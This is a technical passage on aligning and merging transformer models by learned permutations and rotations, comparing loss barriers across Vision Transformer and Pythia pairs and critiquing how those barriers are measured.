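The method trains one permutation of hidden units per feed-forward sublayer, one permutation of heads per attention sublayer, and one rotation for the whole stream. Gradient descent makes small changes to individual numbers, and a permutation matrix with slightly changed entries is no longer a permutation. The algorithm therefore stores an unconstrained matrix Z for each transformation and converts it to a valid one whenever it needs to use it:

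1. Run weight matching and use the result as the starting value of every Z.
2. Convert each Z. For a permutation, solve an assignment problem to find the permutation that picks out the largest total of Z's entries. For the rotation, compute the singular value decomposition Z = UΣVᵀ and take UVᵀ, the orthogonal matrix nearest to Z.
3. Apply the converted matrices to B. The result, π(B), gives the same outputs as B.
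4. Draw λ at random between 0.4 and 0.6 and build the model λA + (1−λ)π(B).
5. Compute this model's ordinary training loss on a batch of data.
6. Backpropagate the loss to the Z matrices and update them with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.
7. Go back to step 2. After the last update, convert every Z once more.

Backpropagation needs a derivative for each operation, and the assignment problem in step 2 doesn't have a useful one. Suppose Z is a 2×2 matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.3 off it. The diagonal total is 1.4 and the off-diagonal total is 0.6, so the converted matrix leaves the two units in place. Changing an entry of Z by 0.01 doesn't change the converted matrix, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent would never update Z.

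The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by using the real conversion in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass. It computes how the loss would change if the entries of the permutation matrix could vary freely, then applies that gradient to Z as if Z were the permutation. If each update in the example lowers the diagonal entries by 0.1 and raises the others by 0.1, the entries are tied after two updates, and the units swap at the third. The gradient is wrong, since it is the derivative of a function that the model doesn't compute, but it lets many small updates in one direction add up to a swap.

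The rotation needs no such trick because UVᵀ varies smoothly with Z, as long as Z stays invertible.

### Which mixtures to train on

Drawing λ from such a narrow range makes sense even though the goal is a low loss along the whole path, because the two ends provide no information about the alignment. At λ = 1 the model is A, so B's transformation has no effect. At λ = 0 it is π(B), which has the same loss as B whatever the transformation. The gradient is therefore zero at both ends and usually small near them.

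Theus and colleagues compared four ways of choosing λ on Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Always using 0.5 gave a low loss at the midpoint but a much higher one on either side, and the results varied more between random seeds. Drawing λ from the whole range gave relatively high barriers, especially around the midpoint. So did drawing it from a bell curve centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is harder to explain because about two thirds of those draws also fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

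The starting point matters more. In runs that began with weight matching, the barrier on test images reached zero within one or two passes through the training data. Runs that began with B in its original order still had a positive barrier after 15 passes. Learned matching can therefore refine weight matching but not replace it.

Theus and colleagues also tried soft permutations, in which each unit of A can correspond to a weighted mixture of B's units. They take the exponential of every entry of Z, then repeatedly rescale the rows and columns until each sums to 1. These steps are differentiable, so this version doesn't use the straight-through estimator. Soft permutations often improved the model at the midpoint, but they generally changed B's function. Drawing λ from the whole range kept the transformed B closer to the original but reduced the gain at the midpoint. That makes sense, because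 the gradient at λ = 0 is no longer zero once the transformation can damage B.

### Zero barriers on small models

The barriers below come from the conference version of Theus and colleagues' paper. Its BookCorpus figures differ from those in the first version by at most 0.02. The first three columns are for Vision Transformers with six or eight layers, and the last two are for GPT-2-style language models with six layers.

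| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny Shakespeare | BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 2.84 | 2.02 | 4.34 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 1.86 | 1.43 | 4.05 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 1.56 |
| Learned matching, stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 1.60 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

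A barrier of 0.00 means no model on the path has a higher loss than the corresponding weighted average of A's and B's losses. The barrier can't be negative, because the path includes A and B. The table therefore doesn't show whether the merged models do better than that weighted average. The barrier of 0.42 on BookCorpus is far below the 4.34 for plain averaging, but it still raises perplexity by about half.

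Allowing rotations makes a large difference on every dataset. If the stream can only be permuted, learned matching does worse than data-free weight matching with a rotation on three of the five datasets. One reason is that no permutation can undo a general rotation between the two streams. But a rotation is also much easier to train than a permutation, so the straight-through estimator may have failed to find better permutations of the stream.

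It is hard to attribute the zero barriers to the alignment step acting as ordinary training. For a stream of width 256, the rotation has 32,640 free parameters, about 1% of the number of weights in the CIFAR models' layers, and every setting of them leaves B's outputs unchanged. Still, the transformation is fitted to one pair of models and may be less useful for connecting other pairs, as were the learned permutations that Ito and colleagues tested.

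### Models of different widths

Theus and colleagues aligned Vision Transformers of widths 256 and 512 on CIFAR-10 by using a rectangular matrix to map the narrower residual stream into the wider one. When they interpolated between the two models, the loss rose notably near the smaller one with both learned matching and weight matching. They report zero-loss interpolation if the mixture is shifted toward the larger model.

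This falls short of linear mode connectivity, which requires a low loss along the whole path. An average that is mostly the large model is also less interesting, because the large model works well on its own. The loss may rise near the small model because of RMSNorm. The widened small model's stream uses only 256 of the 512 available directions, and mixing in a little of the large model adds a component along the other 256. RMSNorm includes this component when it computes the vector's length, so the small model's own signals would come out weaker than those its later layers were trained on. If this is the cause, the component in the unused directions should get longer as the loss rises.

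### Joining more than two models

Theus and colleagues extended their framework to more than two models. Like Crisostomi's C²M³, their method does not use any one of the models as a fixed reference. It aligns every model to a shared reference model, averages the aligned models to get a new reference, and repeats until the result converges.

Theus and colleagues then refine the alignments by gradient descent. Each step draws one share per model instead of a single λ, with the shares adding up to 1, and lowers the loss of the resulting mixture. They draw the shares from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters set to 0.1, which mostly produces mixtures dominated by one model. With two models, fewer than 4% of draws would fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the range that worked best for pairs. It isn't obvious why such lopsided mixtures should suit three or more models.

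Every mixture of three models is a point in a triangle with the original models at its corners. Theus and colleagues plotted the loss over this triangle, and learned matching produced the largest region with a barrier near zero. This is a stronger result than low loss along the three edges, because the loss can still be high in the middle.

### Transforming both models

Li and Shen applied learned matching, with three changes, to much larger public checkpoints, the same pairs for which weight matching had barely helped.

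The most visible one is to transform both models. Their dual learned matching trains a transformation π_A for A and another, π_B, for B, and lowers the loss of

λπ_A(A) + (1−λ)π_B(B),

with λ drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1.

Training leaves the features inside each attention head in an arbitrary arrangement. The algorithm of Theus and colleagues matches heads by their QK and OV products but has no trainable matrix for aligning these features. Li and Shen also train one invertible matrix for each QK circuit and one for each OV circuit, plus a single scale factor for the residual stream. They keep the permutations of heads and hidden units fixed at those found by weight matching.

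The third change is how they keep the matrices valid. Converting Z to the nearest rotation at every step is expensive for large matrices, and they found it unstable. The instability may come from the derivative of the singular value decomposition. The usual formula divides by differences between squared singular values, and all the singular values of a rotation equal 1. Li and Shen use the Cayley transform instead:

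G = (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹, where Sᵀ = −S.

Any S with this antisymmetry gives an exactly orthogonal G, so gradient descent can change S freely without a correction afterwards. In two dimensions, S has a single free number t:

| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | −t |
| t | 0 |

G is then a rotation by an angle of 2·arctan(t), so t = 0 gives no rotation and t = 1 gives a quarter turn. A half turn would need an infinite t, so the Cayley transform can't represent it. The transform can't produce reflections either, so when weight matching requires a reflection, Li and Shen multiply the transform by a pattern of signs that is chosen at the start and stays fixed.

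Each invertible matrix inside a head is the product of a Cayley rotation and LLᵀ, where L is a lower triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries. LLᵀ scales vectors by positive amounts along perpendicular directions. Neither matrix can become exactly singular, so their product always has an inverse.

### Barriers on public checkpoints

In the table below, "learned matching" is the method of Theus and colleagues as Li and Shen ran it. The "enhanced" version adds the new parameterization and the freedom inside heads, but still transforms only one model. The barriers are for ImageNet and Wikipedia text.

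| Loss barrier | Plain averaging | Learned matching | Enhanced, one model | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

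Even the simplest learned method removes most of the barrier for every pair. Dual matching always does best, but moving from learned to enhanced matching helps more than moving from enhanced to dual for every pair. For ViT-Small, enhanced matching lowers the barrier by 0.98, and the second transformation in dual matching lowers it by only another 0.09. For Pythia-160M, the two reductions are closer, at 0.12 and 0.09. The paper's emphasis on dual matching therefore seems somewhat misplaced, since most of the improvement comes from handling one model's symmetries better.

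None of these barriers is zero. Li and Shen call the 0.18 barrier for Pythia-160M near-zero, but it means a perplexity about 20% higher than the baseline. The language-model barriers may also be somewhat too low, because the transformations were fitted to Wikipedia text, which lets the mixtures adapt to it while A and B stay unchanged.

Larger Vision Transformers have lower barriers, but Pythia models show no clear trend with size. Li and Shen report barriers of 0.06 for the pair of Pythia models with 70 million parameters, 0.19 for the 1.4-billion pair and 0.18 for the 6.9-billion pair. A pair of OLMo models with 7 billion parameters has a far higher barrier than all three.

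### Which parts of the method matter

Li and Shen removed parts of dual matching one at a time:

| Loss barrier | ViT-Base | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Without QK transformations | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Without OV transformations | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| Without either | 1.48 | 0.37 |

The OV transformations matter more than the QK transformations in both models. Removing the QK transformations doesn't change Pythia's barrier at all. Pythia's rotary position encoding can only partly explain this, because it applies to just a quarter of each head's dimensions and leaves more than half of the freedom in the queries and keys. Without either kind of transformation, Pythia's barrier is 0.37, almost the same as the 0.39 for ordinary learned matching, even though both models can still be rotated. Removing the scale factor has only a small effect, raising perplexity at the worst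 point on Pythia's path from 82.5 to 86.0.

More freedom doesn't always lower the barrier. For ViT-Base, restricting the matrices inside heads to rotations gave a barrier of 0.88. Allowing any invertible matrix gave 0.97 when gradient descent changed its entries directly and 0.98 when the matrix was written as a matrix exponential, which guarantees an inverse. Every rotation is invertible, so the larger set must contain an alignment at least as good as the best rotation, but gradient descent didn't find one. (A matrix exponential can't produce reflections, but that is a minor restriction.) The extra freedom lowered the barrier only in the form with LLᵀ.

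### Why transforming both models adds no freedom

Li and Shen prove that every path dual matching can produce has an equivalent path in which A stays fixed, so a second trainable transformation doesn't make any new alignments reachable.

Take the rotation of the stream. A matrix that reads from the stream is multiplied by G_Aᵀ in A and by G_Bᵀ in B, while a matrix that writes to it is multiplied by G_A or G_B on the other side. Define R = G_BG_Aᵀ, the rotation of B relative to A. The averaged matrices are then

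λG_AᵀW_inᴬ + (1−λ)G_BᵀW_inᴮ = G_Aᵀ[λW_inᴬ + (1−λ)RᵀW_inᴮ]

λW_outᴬG_A + (1−λ)W_outᴮG_B = [λW_outᴬ + (1−λ)W_outᴮR]G_A.

The brackets contain the averaged model with A left alone and B rotated by R. The same rotation G_A appears outside the brackets at every read and write, and it doesn't change the output because it is a symmetry of the averaged model. The two paths therefore have the same loss at every λ. In two dimensions, for example, rotating A by −20 degrees and B by 30 degrees is equivalent to rotating only B by 50 degrees.

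The other transformations, including permutations and those of the QK and OV circuits, work the same way. For an OV circuit, let M_A and M_B be the matrices inserted after the value matrices, and define R = M_BM_A⁻¹. The averaged value matrix has a factor of M_A on its right and the averaged output matrix has M_A⁻¹ on its left. These factors cancel in the product, which therefore depends on M_A and M_B only through R. For ViT-Base, dual matching nominally has about 2.9 million continuous degrees of freedom, but half of them never affect the loss.

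Dual matching must therefore help by making a good alignment easier to find. Li and Shen suggest that it lets both models move toward a smoother region, or that it splits one complicated transformation into two simpler ones. The first suggestion is hard to reconcile with the proof, at least for the residual stream, because applying G_A to everything rotates the loss landscape without making it smoother.

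The second suggestion is more plausible, and their comparison of starting points gives it some support. One option starts B's trainable transformation at the weight-matching solution. The other applies that solution to B's weights beforehand and starts the transformation at the identity. Both begin with the same merged model.

| Loss barrier | ViT-Base | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| One model, starting at the weight-matching solution | 1.47 | 0.41 |
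| One model, starting at the identity | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| Both models, starting at the weight-matching solution | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Both models, starting at the identity | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The starting point matters a lot when only one model is transformed, but very little when both are. The Cayley transform may explain this, because its angle, 2·arctan(t), changes very little with t near 180 degrees. At 170 degrees, a small change in t has less than 1% of the effect it has at zero. Theus and colleagues found that the weight-matching rotations of their own models contain angles spread almost evenly around the full circle, so some are probably close to 180 degrees. If the same holds for the public checkpoints, part of B's rotation can barely change from the start, unless the fixed signs remove the largest angles. When A is transformed too, it can make the adjustment that B can't.

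This doesn't explain why dual matching still does better when everything starts at the identity. It may act partly like a higher learning rate. Near the identity, the gradients for A and B point in opposite directions, so each update changes their relative rotation by about twice as much as when only B is rotated. Running the one-model version with twice the learning rate would test this, but none of the ablations vary the learning rate.

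### The permutations barely change

Training left the permutations found by weight matching essentially unchanged in the experiments of Theus and colleagues, and completely unchanged in those of Li and Shen. In both papers, the improvement over weight matching therefore came from the continuous transformations.

For the small Vision Transformers, weight matching probably pairs the units well enough and errs mainly in the rotations, because those pairings allowed a barrier of zero. This is less certain where a barrier remains.

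The training setup of Theus and colleagues may have left the permutations little chance to change, even when a change would have helped. If Z starts as a permutation matrix of ones and zeros, a different permutation can replace it only after the entries involved have moved by 0.5 on average. At each step, Adam moves an entry by at most roughly the learning rate, which was 0.0003. Five passes through CIFAR-10 take about 1,950 steps, so an entry could move by about 0.6 if the learning rate stayed constant, and by about 0.3 if it decayed to zero.

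Li and Shen's results are better evidence. Their Vision Transformer runs lasted 100,000 steps, with a learning rate that fell from 0.0001 to 0.00002. If the permutations used the same rate, the permutation entries could have moved by about 6. But Li and Shen also describe permutations as hard to optimize, so a permutation that stays the same for 100,000 steps isn't necessarily the best one.

A simple check would be to solve the assignment problems again after training. Weight matching paired the hidden units using its own rotation of the residual stream, and training then changed that rotation by up to 45 degrees in some directions. If the learned rotation gives the same pairs, the permutations are probably right; if not, alternating between matching and training might lower the barrier further.

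### What it costs

Learned matching is cheap compared with training a model, but much more expensive than weight matching.

| Models | Training the alignment | Training each original model |
|---|---|---|
| Small ViTs, CIFAR | 5 passes through the data | 150 passes |
| GPT-2 style, BookCorpus | a quarter of a pass | 5 passes |
| Pythia, 14M to 1.4B | 50,000 steps, about 410 million tokens | about 300 billion tokens |
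| Pythia-6.9B | 20,000 steps, about 160 million tokens | about 300 billion tokens |

For the larger Vision Transformers, 100,000 steps of 64 images each amount to about five passes through ImageNet. Learning the alignment for these and the smaller Pythia models took between several hours and a day on a single A6000, a workstation graphics card. The models with about 7 billion parameters took roughly a day on four such cards. Li and Shen used a 16-bit number format for everything except the two smallest Pythia models, where it was unstable. Each step takes more memory than an ordinary training step because it needs the weights of both original models to build the merged one.

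The need for data may be a bigger drawback than the computing time. Unlike weight matching, learned matching needs examples suited to the task, with labels for image classifiers, so it is harder to use when the training data is private. The choice of examples also affects which tasks the alignment works well for. Li and Shen trained their alignment only on Wikipedia text, and the merged Pythia models did clearly worse than the originals on commonsense questions.

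Theus and colleagues hope to avoid this trade-off by improving the rotation that weight matching finds without data. Based on their results, this looks feasible for small models, where training mostly made moderate corrections to that rotation. For the public checkpoints, a better rotation would probably not be enough, because the matrices inside the heads also had to change.

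## Measuring the loss along the path between two models

A loss barrier summarizes the loss along a path as one number. It depends on the baseline, the points measured along the path, the test data and the choice of models, so barriers of 0.2 in two different papers may not be comparable.

### Two formulas for the barrier

Write L(λ) for the loss of the model with weights λA + (1−λ)B, and L_A and L_B for the losses of the two endpoints. Verma and Elbayad take the highest loss on the path and subtract the mean of the endpoint losses:

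max L(λ) − (L_A + L_B)/2.

Theus and colleagues compare each point with the matching weighted average of the endpoint losses, and take the largest excess:

max [L(λ) − (λL_A + (1−λ)L_B)].

Suppose A has a loss of 2.0, B has a loss of 3.0, and the loss changes linearly between them. The linear baseline gives a barrier of 0, because every point lies on the line. The mean baseline gives a barrier of 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5, even though no point on the path has a higher loss than B. With the mean baseline, the barrier is always at least half the difference between the endpoint losses.

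The mean baseline can also give the smaller figure. If the loss in this example rose to 3.0 at λ = 0.9, close to the better model, and no higher anywhere else, the mean baseline would still give 0.5, while the linear baseline would give 3.0 − 2.1 = 0.9.

The two barrier formulas agree when the endpoints have the same loss, and otherwise differ by at most half the gap between the endpoint losses. Theus and colleagues call two models linearly connected only if their losses are comparable, which keeps the disagreement small. When the endpoint losses differ, it is safest to report both barriers and both endpoint losses.

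Li and Shen define their barrier with the mean baseline, but two of their reported values match the linear baseline better. Applied to their published paths, the mean baseline gives a barrier of 0.85 for Pythia-14M and 0.19 for Pythia-160M, while the linear baseline gives 0.86 and 0.18, the values they report. The difference is trivial here, but it is a good reason to publish the losses along the whole path.

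### Points, data and pairs

The barrier is a maximum, so sampling too few points can only make it look lower. Li and Shen sample 11 points per path, Verma and Elbayad 21, and Frankle and colleagues 30. For Pythia-160M, perplexity is highest at λ = 0.4, and measuring only the midpoint would have given a barrier of 0.08 instead of 0.18. Even 11 points can be too few where the loss changes quickly. On the path between two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, perplexity is 42.19 at λ = 0.4, 51.80 at 0.5 and 25.16 at 0.6, so the true peak may well lie between two of these points. Each extra point requires one pass over the test data, so adding a few around the peak takes little compute.

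The test data should be separate from the data used for alignment. Theus and colleagues measure barriers on a test split, and so do Li and Shen. For language models, Li and Shen learn the alignments on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and report perplexity on its test articles. Testing on separate articles can reveal whether an alignment has overfitted to the articles used to learn it, but not whether it has adapted to Wikipedia text in general, because the test articles also come from Wikipedia.

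It takes several pairs of models to estimate how much the barrier varies. Theus and colleagues trained Vision Transformers on CIFAR-100 from four seeds. Weight matching gave a mean barrier of 0.69 (standard error 0.21), and learned matching with a permuted stream gave 0.53 (standard error 0.07), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their BookCorpus result comes from one pair and has no standard error.

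Li and Shen also use one pair per model size. On Pythia-1B, they report a barrier of 0.28 for one-sided matching and 0.23 for dual matching. That difference alone would be weak evidence that dual matching is better, but dual matching had the lower barrier for all seven pairs in the comparison. With several models per size, one can form many pairs, but pairs that share a model aren't independent, so resampling whole models instead of pairs gives a more accurate standard error.

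### What to compare the merged model with

Three comparisons belong next to any barrier:

- **Raw interpolation.** The path without alignment shows how much the alignment achieved. For Pythia-1B, the raw barrier is 4.60 and perplexity peaks at about 1,760.
- **The better endpoint.** Anyone who only wants a good model can use the better original and skip the merge.
- **An output ensemble.** Averaging the two models' predicted probabilities shows what they can do together without any averaging of weights.

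An ensemble is a stricter standard than a zero barrier. If A gives the correct word probability p and B gives it probability q, then

−ln(λp + (1−λ)q) ≤ −λ ln p − (1−λ) ln q.

The left side is the ensemble's loss and the right side is the linear baseline, so an ensemble of any two models has no positive barrier. For example, if p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the average of the two losses is 0.92, but an equal ensemble gives the word a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. A merged model could have a barrier of zero and still do much worse than the ensemble.

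Li and Shen report the raw paths and the endpoints' scores, but no score for an ensemble of the two models. Their results therefore show how much alignment helps and how far the merged models fall short of the originals, but not how much of the two models' combined ability weight averaging loses.

### The dip near the endpoints

The next table gives WikiText perplexities after dual matching, which transforms both models. HF-1.8B is a pair of models from Hugging Face, one trained on educational web pages and the other on the Pile. The last column, computed from the paths, is the rise in loss from the lowest point to the highest. Both measures of loss are in nats, the unit for losses that use natural logarithms.

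| Pair | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | Highest | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | Reported barrier | Rise from lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 63.09 | 42.77 | 68.91 | 44.82 | 66.30 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-160M | 71.27 | 45.44 | 82.47 | 47.81 | 64.67 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.31 | 16.72 | 33.76 | 17.45 | 24.46 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1B | 17.69 | 12.99 | 22.25 | 13.12 | 17.64 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
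| Pythia-1.4B | 15.91 | 11.84 | 20.43 | 12.21 | 18.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 13.22 | 9.72 | 15.71 | 9.80 | 12.98 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| HF-1.8B | 15.71 | 11.73 | 26.72 | 11.86 | 15.01 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-7B | 10.83 | 9.84 | 51.80 | 10.09 | 11.61 | 1.53 | 1.66 |

All these paths have the same odd shape. For Pythia-1B, perplexity falls from 17.69 at one endpoint to 12.99 at λ = 0.1, climbs to 22.25 at the midpoint, drops to 13.12 at λ = 0.9 and rises to 17.64 at the other endpoint. The reported barrier of 0.23 is the rise from the endpoints to the midpoint, but the rise is 0.54 when measured from the lowest point on the path.

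This is probably because the alignment adapted the interpolated models to Wikipedia text, though this is an inference. At λ = 0.1, the model is one original plus a tenth of the difference between the two. That tenth acts like a small fine-tuning update, and the learned transformations can turn it in whatever direction most reduces the loss on Wikipedia articles. The endpoints that set the baseline, λ = 0 and λ = 1, have no such update, so they can't adapt.

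Two other results fit this explanation. The raw paths have no dip, since perplexity at λ = 0.1 is 23.82 for Pythia-1B without alignment. The Vision Transformers, whose originals had already trained on ImageNet, hardly improve when Li and Shen learn an alignment on the same images:

| ImageNet accuracy | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | Lowest | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 81.40% | 81.08% | 56.13% | 77.71% | 78.68% |
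| ViT-Base | 84.62% | 84.05% | 63.77% | 79.25% | 79.14% |
| ViT-Large | 85.82% | 85.89% | 69.40% | 82.67% | 82.97% |

(Li and Shen's formula puts model B at λ = 0, but the left-hand endpoints here are probably model A, which had the extra training on ImageNet-21k.)

The loss can dip along the path even when the alignment wasn't trained to reduce it. Verma and Elbayad found dips near both ends of the path between fine-tuned BERTs aligned using only correlations. Mixing may lower the loss by combining what the two models have learned, or it may just make overconfident predictions milder, as raising the temperature of an endpoint's outputs would.

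To test whether the dips in loss come from adaptation to Wikipedia, one can learn the alignment on the kind of text the original models trained on and measure the loss along the path on held-out text of the same kind. For Pythia, that text is the Pile. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that Pythia has no official validation set, but the Pile has one, and *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses part of it to compare Pythia models. If adaptation causes the dips, they should nearly vanish on the Pile. If they remain just as deep, mixing the models lowers the loss for some other reason.

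A second control is to fine-tune each endpoint on the same WikiText tokens and use the fine-tuned endpoints as the baseline. If a fine-tuned Pythia-1B reached a perplexity of about 13, a fair estimate of the barrier would be close to 0.54.

### A low barrier without a working model

The lowest accuracy on the ViT-Large path is 69.4%, while the endpoint models score 85.8% and 83.0%. Li and Shen describe this as maintaining over 69% accuracy. That is a large improvement over raw interpolation, where accuracy falls to 0.1% or less, but it is still 13.6 percentage points below the worse endpoint. The best mixture on the path beats the better endpoint by only 0.07 points.

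The language models do worse on tasks other than predicting Wikipedia text. Li and Shen tested them on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and on two sets of science questions, SciQ and ARC-Easy. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | PIQA | SciQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, original | 66.43 | 81.50 | 51.89 |
| Pythia-410M, raw interpolation | 55.39 | 31.50 | 29.71 |
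| Pythia-410M, learned matching | 55.44 | 56.30 | 33.25 |
| Pythia-410M, dual matching | 55.71 | 60.00 | 35.69 |
| Pythia-1B, original | 70.95 | 83.90 | 56.73 |
| Pythia-1B, raw interpolation | 54.35 | 35.50 | 29.08 |
| Pythia-1B, learned matching | 55.98 | 64.80 | 36.57 |
| Pythia-1B, dual matching | 56.42 | 64.40 | 37.16 |

PIQA questions have two options, so guessing scores 50%. The aligned and merged Pythia-1B scores 56.42%, compared with 70.95% for the original. Its margin over guessing overstates how much ability survived the merge, because raw interpolation scores 54.35% even though the resulting model can barely predict text. Alignment cuts the worst perplexity on the path about 80-fold but adds only about two points on PIQA. On SciQ, however, it recovers more than half of the gap between raw interpolation and the original.

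The original Pythia-410M has a WikiText perplexity of 22.31, about the same as the worst on the merged Pythia-1B's path, but it beats the merged model by 10 points on PIQA, 17 on SciQ and 15 on ARC-Easy. WikiText perplexity is therefore a poor measure of what a merged model can do, at least when the alignment was trained on WikiText.

A lower barrier doesn't necessarily improve performance on other tasks. Dual matching reduces Pythia-1B's barrier from 0.42 to 0.23 compared with ordinary learned matching, but its SciQ score is slightly lower. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText does not guarantee good performance elsewhere, which they attribute to the small training budget and the lack of examples from the tasks. They suggest that a larger budget may help. More varied text seems at least as promising, since more Wikipedia articles might only make the mixtures better at Wikipedia.

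### Do the Pythia pairs start from the same weights?

Each of Li and Shen's Pythia pairs consists of the standard and the deduplicated release of one model size. The two models in a pair probably share their initial weights, although Li and Shen call their checkpoints independently trained.

According to the *pythia 70m* model card from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, the two releases of a given size have the same hyperparameters. The card for a later run, *pythia 160m seed1*, lists 1234 as the random seed of the original models. The same seed and settings would normally produce the same initial weights.

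The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* gives more direct evidence. It treats all the weights of a model as one long vector and compares early releases of the standard and deduplicated Pythia-2.8B. Their cosine similarity was 0.993 after 1,000 training steps and 0.43 at the end. Unrelated random matrices would have a cosine similarity near zero. Normalization gains start at 1 in every model and raise the overall figure somewhat, so the final 0.43 is hard to interpret. But they can't explain 0.993, so these two models almost certainly started from the same weights.

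Li and Shen didn't use the 2.8-billion size, so the two models in each of their pairs probably started from the same weights. EleutherAI has published the weights from before the first training step, so anyone can check this by comparing the two step-0 checkpoints of each size. The comparison should leave out gains and biases, which may be identical even if the other starting weights differ.

When no initial checkpoint is available, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers statistical tests that use the trained models. The paper checks these tests on two models trained on the same data with different initial weights and data orders. The tests did not flag the models as related at any of four points between 100 million and 18 billion training tokens, so similar training alone does not seem to cause false positives.

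Even if the models started from the same weights, the merging results would not be trivial. Frankle and colleagues found that image networks with identical initial weights usually could not be averaged successfully, and the loss is very high along the Pythia paths without alignment. But part of the original order of units may survive training, which would make alignment easier. This might also help explain why weight matching made Pythia-410M worse than not reordering its units, since reordering could destroy a partly correct order.

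The pairs from other families are harder to connect. OLMo-7B has a barrier of 1.53, compared with 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B, and HF-1.8B has 0.55, compared with 0.19 for Pythia-1.4B. This is consistent with the Pythia pairs having an advantage from shared initialization, but the families also differ in data and training, and the other pairs may share initializations too. It would be more informative to count how many hidden units a good alignment leaves in place and compare that with the one per layer expected by chance.

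### Pairs that differ only by seed

The Pythia pairs also differ in their training data. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* gives the Pile's size as 300 billion tokens and the deduplicated version's as 207 billion. Both models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the deduplicated one went through its data almost one and a half times. Charts in *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models, mark where this second pass began. A barrier between the two models therefore reflects their different data as well as their separate training, while a shared starting point may lower it.

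The Vision Transformer pairs differ in data too, except perhaps for ViT-Large, whose second model comes from a different collection of checkpoints.

The MultiBERTs that Verma and Elbayad merged are a cleaner test, since they differ only in their initial weights and the order of training batches. PolyPythias makes the same test possible for Pythia by adding nine runs with new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original run, that makes ten models and 45 pairs per size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* treats these ten as independent samples and analyzes five of them. Li and Shen have already merged models at four of the sizes, so repeating their experiment on pairs of seeds would be straightforward and would provide the missing standard errors.

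Two details of the releases could spoil such a comparison. Pythia Paths, a website with notes on the Pythia releases, reports that until late February 2026 the repositories named for the standard 14M and 31M models held models trained on deduplicated data. Anyone who downloaded the original 14M model before then and compared it with a run from a new seed would have been comparing models that differed in training data as well as seed. Two of the 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, also had spikes in their training loss, so a study should report results with and without those runs.

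EleutherAI also offers variants that differ only in initial weights or only in data order. Li and Shen's method could be run on pairs of each kind, with the same alignment data and budget. If the pairs that share initial weights have much lower barriers after alignment, the low barriers between the standard and deduplicated releases are probably due in part to shared initial weights.

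## Finding out why a barrier remains

A barrier can remain after alignment because the search failed, the method left out some symmetries, activations shrink in the averaged model, the models are too narrow, or the models learned different things. The loss curve alone rarely shows which cause is responsible, and several can act at once. Some tests take minutes and others require training new models, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones.

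| Possible cause | What it looks like | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| Failed search | The result depends on the starting point | Align a model with a scrambled copy of itself |
| Missing or invalid symmetries | The barrier falls when the method gains a new kind of transformation, or the transformed model gets worse | Scramble the copy with every known symmetry |
| Shrinking activations | Variance in the averaged model falls from layer to layer | Run the averaged model on a few thousand examples |
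| Too little width | Wider pairs have lower barriers | Train pairs at several widths |
| Different data or optimizer | Pairs that differ only by seed have lower barriers | Train pairs that differ in one factor at a time |

### Aligning a model with its own scrambled copy

An alignment method can be tested on a trained model A and a copy B made by applying a random symmetry to A. Undoing the symmetry turns B back into A, so a perfect alignment exists, and a good method should bring the barrier down to zero, apart from rounding error. If it doesn't, its failures on independently trained models can't be attributed to the models. The simulated annealing method of Entezari and colleagues failed this test on ResNets.

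The test can also show where the search goes wrong. Because the correct alignment is known, one can count the correctly placed heads and hidden units in each layer and measure the error in the rotation of the residual stream.

Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because the scrambled copy is much easier to align than a real second model. Every unit in A has an exact copy in B, with a correlation of 1, whereas the average correlation in the aligned MultiBERTs didn't exceed 0.3 in any layer. The rotation is even easier to recover, because each row of the embedding matrix belongs to the same token in both models. Weight matching can recover it exactly from the embeddings alone, provided the embeddings span the full width of the residual stream.

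A harder version of the test uses two copies that split late in training, so they differ but can still be averaged. The researcher measures the barrier between them, scrambles one copy, and checks whether the method recovers about the same barrier. Splitting the copies earlier makes the test more realistic, up to the point where they can no longer be averaged even before scrambling.

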